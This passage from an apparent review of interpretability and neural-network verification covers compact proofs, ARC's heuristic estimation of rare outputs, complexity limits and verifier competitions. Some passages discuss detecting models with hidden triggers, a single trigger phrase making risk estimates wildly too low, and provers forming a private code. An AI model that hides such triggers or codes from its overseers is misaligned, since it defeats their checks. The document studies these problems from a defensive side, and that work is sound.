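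In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total contributions to a neuron. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction error. In one test on a middle layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of a moderately penalised crosscoder's full performance, compared with 10% for the ordinary one. In automated tests, the penalised crosscoder's features were about as easy to describe in words as the ordinary one's. The measure of dominance also picked out unusual activity in a model with a hidden trigger.

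These are useful results about crosscoders, but they don't prove a bound for the whole language model. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds for a given MLP layer, but errors can compound from layer to layer and are too large to give an informative bound for the full model. The paper also doesn't fully cover attention or layer normalisation, which rescales activations. Even for MLPs, the experiments choose the dominant feature separately for each token, and the paper leaves extending the proof to this case for future work.

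### Is a tight bound a fair grade for an explanation?

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare ways of judging interpretability research and favour compact proofs because they take both accuracy and simplicity into account. A better explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less. Tightness alone would be a poor measure because brute force always gives the tightest bound.

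Counting operations doesn't entirely solve this problem, because a fairly short proof can still use brute-force computation for some parts of the network. Gross and colleagues, for example, found no efficient way to bound the table that describes how the attention head copies numbers, so their programs calculate it in full. The resulting bounds confirm that the head copies correctly but explain little about how its weights do this. Wu and colleagues' program runs the idealised network only once but still has to bound how much the trained network differs from it for every pair. Unexplained dimensionality helps because it counts these calculated tables separately from the total computation.

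A bound can also be poor because of the proof rather than the explanation. In the task of finding the largest number, one algebraic step in the proof raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the explanation. Stander and colleagues' explanation got a bound of 0% on S₅, but the patterns it describes are real, and Wu and colleagues show that their own explanation accounts for them. They also acknowledge that some of the worst-case assumptions in their program for Stander's explanation may have been stronger than necessary.

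Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it. They found roughly the opposite for tests that intervene on a network's activations. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't have been using the proposed mechanism, the results were in the same direction as before. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, though failing it could be strong evidence against one.

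A failed proof can still help researchers find where an explanation is wrong. All of Wu and colleagues' networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so checking for those properties didn't reveal that the networks differed. When the new proof failed on many of them, the researchers inspected the weights and found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation, some because they were missing certain neurons and others because they used inconsistent vectors. About ten more networks had neither fault but still fell short of a 95% bound, so the problem there could lie in either the explanation or the proof.

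## Why do the bounds become so loose, and can estimates replace them?

Many of the bounds proven so far are much weaker than the true values. For example, the sub-cubic proofs by Gross and colleagues guarantee 70.2% accuracy for networks that are right 99.9% of the time. To keep a proof short, researchers replace complicated steps with simpler ones. They allow for the worst error each replacement could cause, and these allowances add up to a loose bound.

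### Where the looseness comes from

Some of the looseness comes from bounding nonlinear steps with straight lines. If the input to a ReLU lies between −a and b, the tightest line above the ReLU is too high by ab/(a + b) at zero. For an input between −1 and 1, that is 0.5, which is why linear bounds on the toy network gave −1/2 at the origin instead of the true value of 0. The gap grows in proportion to the input's range, so loose limits on one layer also loosen the lines in the next.

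Bounds also get looser when a method discards how values depend on each other. Suppose two values each lie between −1 and 1, and each layer rotates the point they define by 45 degrees. After one layer, each value can be as large as √2, so interval bounds put both between −1.41 and 1.41. These bounds form a larger square whose corners no rotated point reaches. A second layer raises the limits to 2, although the two rotations together map the original square onto itself. After eight layers, every point is back where it started, but the interval bounds are 16 times too wide. Linear bounds would be exact here, but they lose some of the same information at every ReLU that could be either on or off.

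Errors also grow as they pass from layer to layer. Suppose an explanation replaces each layer f with a simpler version g. If the layer's real input is x and the explanation's input is y, the difference between their outputs is

f(x) − g(y) = [f(x) − f(y)] + [f(y) − g(y)].

The first bracket compares the same layer on two inputs, so it is at most K times the difference between x and y, where K is the most the layer can magnify a difference. The second bracket is the new error from simplifying the layer, which is at most some number e. The error bound therefore follows the rule

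new bound = K × old bound + e,

which is also the rule behind the crosscoder proof. Starting from zero, the bound after L layers is

e × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)) = e × (K^L − 1)/(K − 1), if K isn't 1.

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After 12 layers it is 0.01 × 4,095, or about 41.

If K = 1, the worst case is that all the errors point the same way, and the bound is L × e. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of L.

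| Assumption | After 12 layers | After 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| K = 2, worst case | 41 | about 10²⁸ |
| K = 1, worst case | 0.12 | 1 |
| K = 1, typical size of independent errors | 0.035 | 0.1 |

Cancellation alone wouldn't help much with K = 2. If every layer doubled every error, independent errors would still typically reach about 24 after 12 layers. But K measures only how much a layer magnifies differences in its worst direction. Suppose each layer works on 768 numbers, doubling differences along one direction and halving them along the other 767. K is still 2, but the layer shrinks an error in a random direction by about half. If the errors reaching each layer are unrelated to the direction it doubles, the total stays near 0.012, while the proven bound is 41. Proving a figure close to 0.012 would require showing that, for every input, the errors don't line up with the directions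 the layers double.

### Noise that has no pattern

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with their networks for finding the largest of four numbers. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and replacing the whole table with its main pattern causes little error. To avoid multiplying the matrices, the researchers simplified each one separately and assumed the leftover errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound was trivial.

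An error in one matrix could line up with the strongest part of the next, which would magnify it. This mostly doesn't happen in the trained networks, but the researchers knew no way to show that without multiplying out the matrices, which the shorter proof was supposed to avoid.

A better argument can sometimes fix a trivial bound. When the researchers simplified the direct path from the last number to the output, a standard way of bounding the remainder proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%, or fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million sequences. Bounding the difference between two output scores instead raised the figure to 63.3%, because only these differences determine the model's answer. A similar argument about differences between attention scores raised the bound from 28.4% to 67.5% in proofs that simplified the attention table as a whole. But the researchers speculate that in many networks there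 is no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up from layer to layer.

Small errors may largely cancel without any underlying reason that a proof could use. Suppose an output contains 1,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01 with no pattern. They typically add up to about 0.3, but the total could be as high as 10. We can check the total for one input by adding up its errors. A different input changes the signs, and without a pattern that links the inputs, we have to do the sum again, so a proof that covers every input comes close to checking each one by brute force.

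### Assuming independence until someone finds a pattern

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, concluded that proofs are the wrong long-term goal for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it says that mathematicians often can't prove that structure is absent, even when they all expect it to be. For instance, a tenth of the digits of π seem to be 0, but ARC lists this among facts widely considered out of reach of proof.

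ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. These give a best guess based on the structure people have pointed out, and assume by default that there is no other structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu called this default "the presumption of independence" in 2022. For example, if an AND gate combines two parts of a circuit that each output TRUE half the time, the presumption of independence gives an estimate that the gate outputs TRUE a quarter of the time. If someone then notices that one part always outputs the opposite of the other, the estimate falls to zero. Such a discovery can't overturn a proof, because a proof already allows for every relationship that could exist.

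Researchers who study circuits already reason like this informally. ARC's example is an image network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector. To prove anything about the later neuron, researchers would have to rule out that some other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, they assume that no neuron does unless somebody finds one.

Gabriel Wu, then a visiting researcher at ARC, tested the idea on Gross and colleagues' network. He followed roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them. His estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds, but they no longer guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

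### Counting surprise in bits

Without a proof, researchers need another way to grade an explanation. ARC suggests surprise accounting, which totals the information needed to state the explanation and the surprise that remains once we accept it. If an outcome has probability p under the explanation, seeing it adds log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so an outcome with probability one half adds one bit.

Its worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. Both halves of the circuit take the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their two outputs. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

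| Explanation so far | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves match in a regular way | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE outputs are equally likely, so each input adds one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise of a TRUE output to 0.415 bits per input. Stating that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit.

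The pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits to state and raises the probability of TRUE only to 0.781, so the total hardly changes. But once we add the pattern of AND and OR gates, we can deduce that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. The final OR gate must then output TRUE, so no surprise remains. Of the three explanations, only this last one is a proof.

Surprise accounting measures both parts in bits, so it gives a single score, unlike a proof's length and tightness. By this score, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. ARC hopes to search for explanations automatically by minimising the total. However, a search could easily miss a step like the one in the third row, which lowers the total by only 0.08 bits but makes later improvements possible.

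### Estimating how often something rare happens

The main use ARC has in mind is estimating the probability of outputs too rare to show up in testing. A test on 10,000 random inputs probably won't catch a failure that happens once in a million runs, and it can't distinguish that rate from one in a trillion.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how knowing the structure could help estimate a very small probability. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately takes about three million.

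Early experiments used small language models with one to four layers. Jacob Hilton of ARC reported in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods using the models' internals beat ordinary sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. Importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output, did better still.

ARC then set a more precise target, the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that, for any network design, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same time. The method may use an explanation of the particular network, as long as it is not much longer than the network's list of weights. The explanation is meant for an algorithm, and a person might find it as incomprehensible as the weights.

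ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main requirement is never to assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose a network reads 20 bits, a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method corrects only the 100 known cases and keeps an average of 0 for the rest, so its estimate is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. The method can raise its estimate to 1 only if there is a known structural reason for the network to keep outputting 1.

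### Comparisons with sampling at equal cost

The best results so far are for untrained networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate such a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer with summary statistics called cumulants. The first are averages and covariances, which measure how values vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve.

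If the input to a single ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and variance about 0.34. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is again close to a bell curve, and the calculation repeats until it reaches the final layer. Tracking cumulants beyond the mean and variance gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

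In a wide network, two different neurons are only weakly related, so a rough formula for their covariance is good enough. But every neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and using the same formula for its variance gives an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The method therefore has to treat variances separately. Without this and a second correction, it performed worse than sampling in wide networks.

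Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a given small error in less time than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and for polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it bounds the error on average over random weights. The experiments did use ReLU, in networks 256 neurons wide, and compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations:

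- With two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000.
- With four, the factor was between about 10 and 100.
- With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked the most cumulants.

The advantage over sampling was clearest for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output exceeded a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. The typical error was under 30% even for probabilities around one in 570,000, where sampling does worse than always guessing zero.

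These comparisons count operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised the code for real hardware.

Depth is a more basic weakness. In June 2026, ARC said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows", and invited others to improve on them. Contestants could use any technique within a fixed budget of operations. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries for 32-layer networks tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then switched to networks four times as wide and half as deep, to make cumulant methods more competitive.

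ARC has also matched sampling on some problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers random logic formulas and random matrices, which again involve no training.

A sampler's squared error after N samples shrinks like 1/N, so the sum of its errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC had made the stronger conjecture that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, by enough that the corresponding sum stays finite. On 4 December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model and checked in Lean. The counterexample refutes one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false.

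The matching sampling principle requires only that mechanistic estimates perform as well as sampling, so it is not refuted. But the stronger conjecture might have given ARC a formal test to replace the undefined word "mechanistic", and ARC now has less hope of finding a simple test.

### When an estimate is wrong

If a compact proof rests on a false explanation, the bound gets looser but stays true, whereas a heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction, by any amount. In the example with three conditions, suppose a single unusual phrase triggers all of them. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in a million, and the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is too low by a factor of a trillion. Nothing in the calculation would reveal this error. Ten thousand test runs would almost certainly show no catastrophe under either probability, so the estimate is hardest to check when the event is too rare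 to measure by sampling.

Wu and colleagues' theorem gives an average guarantee for typical random weights, which doesn't help much for a trained network because training selects particular weights. ARC explains that its current method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, and that certain complicated departures can matter much more in a trained network.

ARC defends heuristic estimates with a "No-Coincidence Principle", described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers. According to this principle, if a network behaves very differently from a sound heuristic estimate, there must be a structural reason, and an explanation can include that reason and correct the estimate. For example, the explanation would mention the phrase that triggers all three conditions. The estimate's reliability then depends on a thorough search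 for structure, whereas a proof has to allow for all the structure that could exist.

Even if the principle is true, it guarantees only that a reason exists, not that anyone can find it. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

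That plan shifts some of the trust to whatever writes the explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC argues that the estimator needn't be able to verify the explanation it receives, because a successful method would be accurate on average over the randomness of training. Without that check, a wrong explanation could produce a wrong estimate.

So far, there is little evidence that the plan works for trained networks. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with two layers, only one of them trained. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, acknowledges that the field isn't close to fully understanding even these. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using a network's structure to get a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

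## How large a model can these methods handle?

Proofs about explanations have reached image classifiers with 17 million parameters, but only single layers of language models. Part of the difficulty is that several of the problems involved are hard for any algorithm in the worst case. The rest depends on the network and the quality of the software.

### What complexity theory rules out

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows like a power of the problem's size and not exponentially. Deciding whether some change to the free features can flip a prediction is in NP, because running the network once on a proposed input shows whether the prediction flips. The problem is also NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers think is impossible.

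The proof encodes logic formulas as networks. For example, the condition "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which on yes-or-no inputs is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Any formula made of such conditions can be turned into a small network with one unit per condition, plus a few units that reject values between 0 and 1. The network can then reach a certain output exactly when the formula can be true.

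Checking that a set of features is sufficient means checking that *no* change to the other features flips the prediction. This is coNP-complete, because the opposite question, whether some change does flip it, is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues call the sufficiency check itself NP-complete, as people often do. The difference matters in practice because a single counterexample is a short proof that a set is insufficient, but nobody knows a form of short proof of sufficiency that works for every network.

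Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They also showed that finding a smallest sufficient set is harder still, because it requires searching for a small set of features and checking that no setting of the other features changes the prediction. This puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Even a program that answered every NP question instantly would probably not make it fast to solve.

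| Problem | ReLU network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | coNP-complete | Fast |
| Find a minimal sufficient set | One check per feature | Fast |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Compute exact Shapley values | #P-hard | Fast |

The last row holds because Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output when the value function averages over all inputs. A fast way to compute them would therefore also be a fast way to compute the average. For a network that answers yes or no, the average can be used to work out how many inputs get a "yes", and counting those is as hard as counting the solutions to a logic formula.

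The difficulty of finding a circuit depends on how much the circuit has to match. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies many versions of the problem for multi-layer perceptrons. Most are intractable, and many remain so even when an approximate answer is enough. But finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is fast. Suppose a network has 1,000 components, removed one at a time in a fixed order. The full network matches itself and the empty circuit doesn't, so at some point removing one more component must break the match. Binary search finds such a point in about ten checks, and with a single input each check only requires running the circuit once. Hadad and colleagues use the same search, but each of their checks is a verification problem over a whole region, so ten checks can still take a long time.

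*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) traces some of these differences to whether fixing more features always improves an explanation. Suppose a model outputs 1 unless x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the input is (1,1). With neither feature fixed, a random input gets the same output three-quarters of the time. Fixing x₁ at 1 lowers this to one half, so adding a feature can make an explanation worse. But averaged over all inputs, fixing x₁ raises the agreement from 0.625 to 0.75, and fixing a feature never lowers this average. The paper uses this property, among others, to prove that some explanations of a model's overall behaviour are fast to compute, even for neural networks. Computing the corresponding explanations of single predictions remains NP-hard. The fast results concern how often a prediction stays the same, so they don't replace a worst-case proof that it never changes.

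In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) reports that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The table above still holds, because NP-, coNP- and #P-hardness are defined by comparing problems with each other, without assuming the ETH. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that some problems stay hard when certain measures of the network or circuit are small. Results of this type usually rest on a separate conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. The ETH implied this conjecture, so the refutation removes one argument for it but doesn't show whether it is true.

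### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Hardness results describe the worst network of a given size, and real networks can be much easier. Verifiers can handle even the networks built from logic puzzles when they are small. The 2026 verification competition included 100 of these, with between 2 and 100 variables, and allowed about 100 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved all 100.

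At the other extreme, many problems need hardly any search. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries linear bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It solved 46% of the main track.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Another set of problems in the competition came from a program that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs can be either on or off, which makes the network harder to verify.

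Undecided ReLUs also make parameter count a poor guide to running time. De Palma and colleagues explained how two convolutional networks classified digits. The larger network has about 79 times as many parameters as the smaller but only about nine times as many ReLUs, and its explanations took about seven times as long. The comparison is rough because the times are averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger.

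### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The 2025 competition had 16 sets of problems in its main track and nine in a second track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 24 and six. In both years, the time limits for the problems in a set could normally total at most six hours, and each verifier ran on a single rented machine with at most one graphics processor. In 2026, the limit for one problem ranged from about 20 seconds to an hour.

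The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows some of its results. "Refuted" means it found a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Typical limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected, small images | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
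| Residual, CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Binarised, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 has by far the most parameters of the models here, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property for it. Some of these properties let only one pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 input values vary.

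The transformers are about 1,600 times smaller than GPT-2 small, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. Their designers also simplified them by replacing the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is easier to bound. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the cases when each input value could change by at most 1/255. That figure excludes cases that a simpler method could easily prove, because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, had removed them.

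A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but this is weak evidence that it handles transformers better. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases where an attack succeeded, so a verifier that answered "proved" every time would probably not be caught when it was wrong. ACT received ten penalties on other problems.

For text, the competition verified only a small classifier that sits on top of a language model, so the proofs don't cover the language model itself. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30. A network with 128 hidden units uses these to sort sentences into two classes, such as whether or not a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint by Duong, Le and Nguyen, proposes a way of bounding large GPT models.

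Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for Vibecheck, which came second and solved 3,108 problems. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that users needn't trust the verifier.

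### From one proof to a whole explanation

Each problem in the competition is a single check, whereas an explanation can take hundreds or thousands of checks. An image for VGG16 has 50,176 pixels. If a deletion algorithm tested them one at a time and each check took the full 20 minutes, one explanation would take almost two years. Testing pixels in batches would help, but explaining a network would still take much longer than verifying it.

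The table gives one of the largest examples for each family of methods. The rows don't rank the methods, because they prove different things.

| Method | Network | Cost | Trained to be verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient sets (De Palma and colleagues) | Convolutional, 17.2 million parameters, 230,000 ReLUs | 1.2–1.8 hours per image | Yes |
| Bounded Shapley values (Boetius and colleagues) | Two layers of 32 units, 60 features | 13 s for bounds within 10% | Not required |
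| Worst-case circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Image network with 72 filters | 50–90 min per circuit | Not required |
| Replacement networks (Ladner and Althoff) | One layer of Llama 3.2 1B | About 1.4 min per layer and sentence on GPT-2 | Optional, for the replacement network |
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | Transformer with one layer and one attention head | Under 2 min for a whole task, once someone has written the argument | Not required |
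| Sampling certificates for circuits (*Certified Circuits*) | ResNet-101 | 1,000 runs of a discovery method | Not required |

The first row covers verifier-optimal explanations. On the same network, a standard explanation of a CIFAR-10 photograph took about seven hours. Sampling certificates could handle much larger models, but they give weaker assurance.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

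If proofs are too expensive for ordinary networks, one option is to build different ones. Certified training adds a penalty for loose bounds, so that the finished network is easier to verify. This costs a lot of accuracy. Ordinary networks classify over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ladner and colleagues give the results for six networks from a recent certified training method, including these two:

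| Allowed change per value | Accuracy | Share proved correct and stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Even for these networks, verification is slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 cases across the six networks.

Certified training can also leave little to explain. If no change of up to ε can flip a prediction, the empty set is a sufficient explanation. De Palma and colleagues therefore had to allow larger changes than their networks had been trained to resist. They used 0.25 for digit networks trained at 0.2, and four and eight times the training value for CIFAR-10.

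### Models that add up separate parts

Neural additive models restrict the architecture instead, using a separate small network for each feature. They are the simplest version of the additive models that Refaeli and colleagues explained. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses their structure to find a smallest sufficient set with few checks.

Suppose a prediction is 5 points above the decision threshold, and varying each of four features alone can lower the score by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6 points. Because the drops add up, letting the first two features vary lowers the score by at most 3 points, but letting the third vary too could lower it by 7, which would cross the threshold. The other two features therefore form a smallest sufficient set. Once the drops are sorted, binary search finds how many features can vary, so the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of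 the number of features. The proof is exact up to the precision of the verifier's bounds on each small network.

The drawback of additive models is that features can't interact. An additive model can still represent the earlier loan rule by approving the loan when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3, but it can't represent XOR. XOR would require the scores for (0,1) and (1,0) to be above the threshold and those for (0,0) and (1,1) to be below it, but in an additive model the two pairs of scores have the same sum.

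How much this reduces accuracy depends on the task. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) compared linear and nonlinear classifiers that read the same list of concepts, such as "mug" or "metal". A linear classifier is a more restricted kind of additive model. On ImageNet, the linear classifier scored 68.6% and the nonlinear one 69.0%. On COCOLogic, whose classes are defined by logical combinations of objects, the scores were 58.8% and 70.1%, respectively.

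### Models that produce their own explanations

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) instead train a network to mark a set of input features as an explanation along with each prediction. During training, they keep the marked features, change the rest and run the network again, penalising it if its prediction changes or if it marks too many features. They report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks and much faster explanations than methods that search for a set afterwards. However, the training only encourages the marked features to be sufficient for the prediction. Guaranteeing this for a particular input would still require running a verifier, but for one check instead of hundreds.

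Turan and colleagues' Neural Concept Verifier uses a game between three networks. A frozen model scores an image on a list of concepts. Merlin, the helpful prover, then picks a few concepts, and Arthur, the classifier, sees only those and either names a class or declines to answer. Without an opponent, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. For example, Merlin might pick "sky" for every cat and "grass" for every dog, even if both appear in every photograph. To discourage this, a second prover, Morgana, tries to mislead Arthur. She could pick "sky" for a dog, so Arthur does better if he ignores the code and relies on concepts that distinguish the classes.

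Two scores measure the result. Completeness is how often Arthur gives the right class from Merlin's concepts. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 accuracy | Neural Concept Verifier completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 67.0% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 75.4% | 97.87% |

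The system scored nine percentage points below ResNet-50 on ImageNet but beat it on the other two datasets. Some of that advantage probably comes from CLIP, which scores the concepts and was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. An earlier version of the game that picked pixels instead of concepts scored 35% on ImageNet.

"Soundness" here is a success rate measured against one trained opponent, Morgana, which differs from what the term means for a verifier. A stronger Morgana might find concepts that fool Arthur more often. Declining to answer also counts as success, so a classifier that always declined would score 100%.

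Merlin's concepts are also not a sufficient set in the earlier sense. Arthur's answer depends only on the concepts Merlin shows him, but Merlin sees every concept when choosing which to show. If a concept he left out changes, Merlin may choose differently, and Arthur's answer may change.

The game does come with a theorem. For each class, it gives a lower bound on how much information Merlin's concepts carry about whether an image belongs to that class:

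information ≥ H(Y) − H_b(p).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about class membership, in bits, before seeing the concepts. The probability p is how often an image that shares the selected concepts has the same membership, and H_b(p) is the uncertainty that remains at that rate. If half of all images belong to the class and p is 0.9, the concepts carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. But if the class is one of 1,000 equally common classes, H(Y) is only 0.011 bits, and the bound is above zero only if p is over 0.999.

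Turan and colleagues didn't measure this bound. Estimating p directly requires the same selected concepts to recur across images, which rarely happens with CLIP's continuous scores. Bounding p using completeness and soundness requires assumptions about how features are correlated and how strong Morgana is compared with Merlin, and in general nobody can check these assumptions from data. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as motivation for their method.

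The game also doesn't stop a model from learning the wrong rule. In one test on computer-generated scenes, every training image contained a misleading clue, such as a colour that always went with one class. The system's accuracy was 99.4% on new images with the clue and 94.2% on those without it. A nonlinear classifier trained on the same concepts without the game did slightly better on the images without the clue, at 95.0%. The game did help when 5% of the training images lacked the clue, with the system scoring 98.9% and the classifier 96.1%.

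## Can an explanation be proved and still mislead?

A proof about an explanation establishes a precise statement, such as "the circuit's output stays within 0.1 of the network's throughout this region". People then add an interpretation, such as "this is how the network recognises stop signs", which can be false even if the proved statement is true.

Suppose a network doubles x₁, doubles x₂ and adds the results. Someone explains it as adding the two inputs and then doubling the sum. Both procedures give 2x₁ + 2x₂, so a verifier would certify that their outputs agree everywhere with δ = 0. But at (0.3, 0.5) the network's intermediate values are 0.6 and 1.0, while the explanation's is 0.8, which the network never computes. An engineer who trusted the explanation might remove one doubling step, expecting x₁ + x₂, and get x₁ + 2x₂ instead.

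Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) name the two standards in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate values it gives for each layer also closely match the model's activations over some distribution of data. The explanation above has perfect behavioural faithfulness but lacks explanatory faithfulness.

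Most existing guarantees are behavioural. Sufficient sets concern the predicted class, Hadad and colleagues' certificates bound a difference in outputs, and compact proofs bound accuracy. A tight compact proof is also indirect evidence for the mechanism it uses. A circuit at least consists of the network's own components, but replacing everything else with zeros may give those components values they never have in the full network. Ladner and Althoff's certificates come closer to the second standard because they compare activations inside the model, but only for one layer at a time.

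### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contains 85 circuits that give the right answer on all the validation data. When they interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

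They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test each group, they patched in values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

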